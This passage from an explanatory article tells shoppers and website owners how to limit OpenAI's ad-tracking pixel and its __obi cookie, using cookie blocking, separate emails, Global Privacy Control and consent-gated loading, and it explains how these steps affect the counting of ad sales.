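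For most people, blocking third-party cookies is the most useful step against __obi, because it works however OpenAI labels the cookie. Giving shops a different email address from the one used for ChatGPT also makes matching harder. Each step has to be taken before a purchase, since neither can take back data that a shop has already sent.

Cookie settings also can't stop a shop from uploading a list of its customers' email addresses or phone numbers to OpenAI. The Insider's *Реклама в ChatGPT подбирается по личным данным пользователей*, citing tests by 404 Media, reports that OpenAI says it usually deletes these lists within a day and doesn't tell advertisers which people it matched.

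Californians can also use Global Privacy Control, a browser signal that tells every website they visit not to sell or share their data. State law requires browsers to have such a signal built in from January 2027. The signal won't necessarily stop a shop from using the pixel only to measure its ads.

### What website owners can do

At least for visitors from Europe, the table maker's owner should load OpenAI's script only after a visitor agrees, and program his server not to report orders from people who refuse.

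He can also turn off automatic advanced matching in Ads Manager, though the pixel would still send page addresses and the orders he reports. A shop that sells medical equipment should also keep the pixel off sensitive pages. Schipper warns that developers choose descriptive page addresses to help their pages appear in search results, and that an advertising company can now learn about visitors from those addresses.

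These precautions make the shop's results harder to interpret. If ads led to 10 sales a month and 4 of the buyers refused tracking, Ads Manager would show about 6, unless OpenAI estimated the rest. The owner can compare ad spending with total sales before deciding that the ads have failed.
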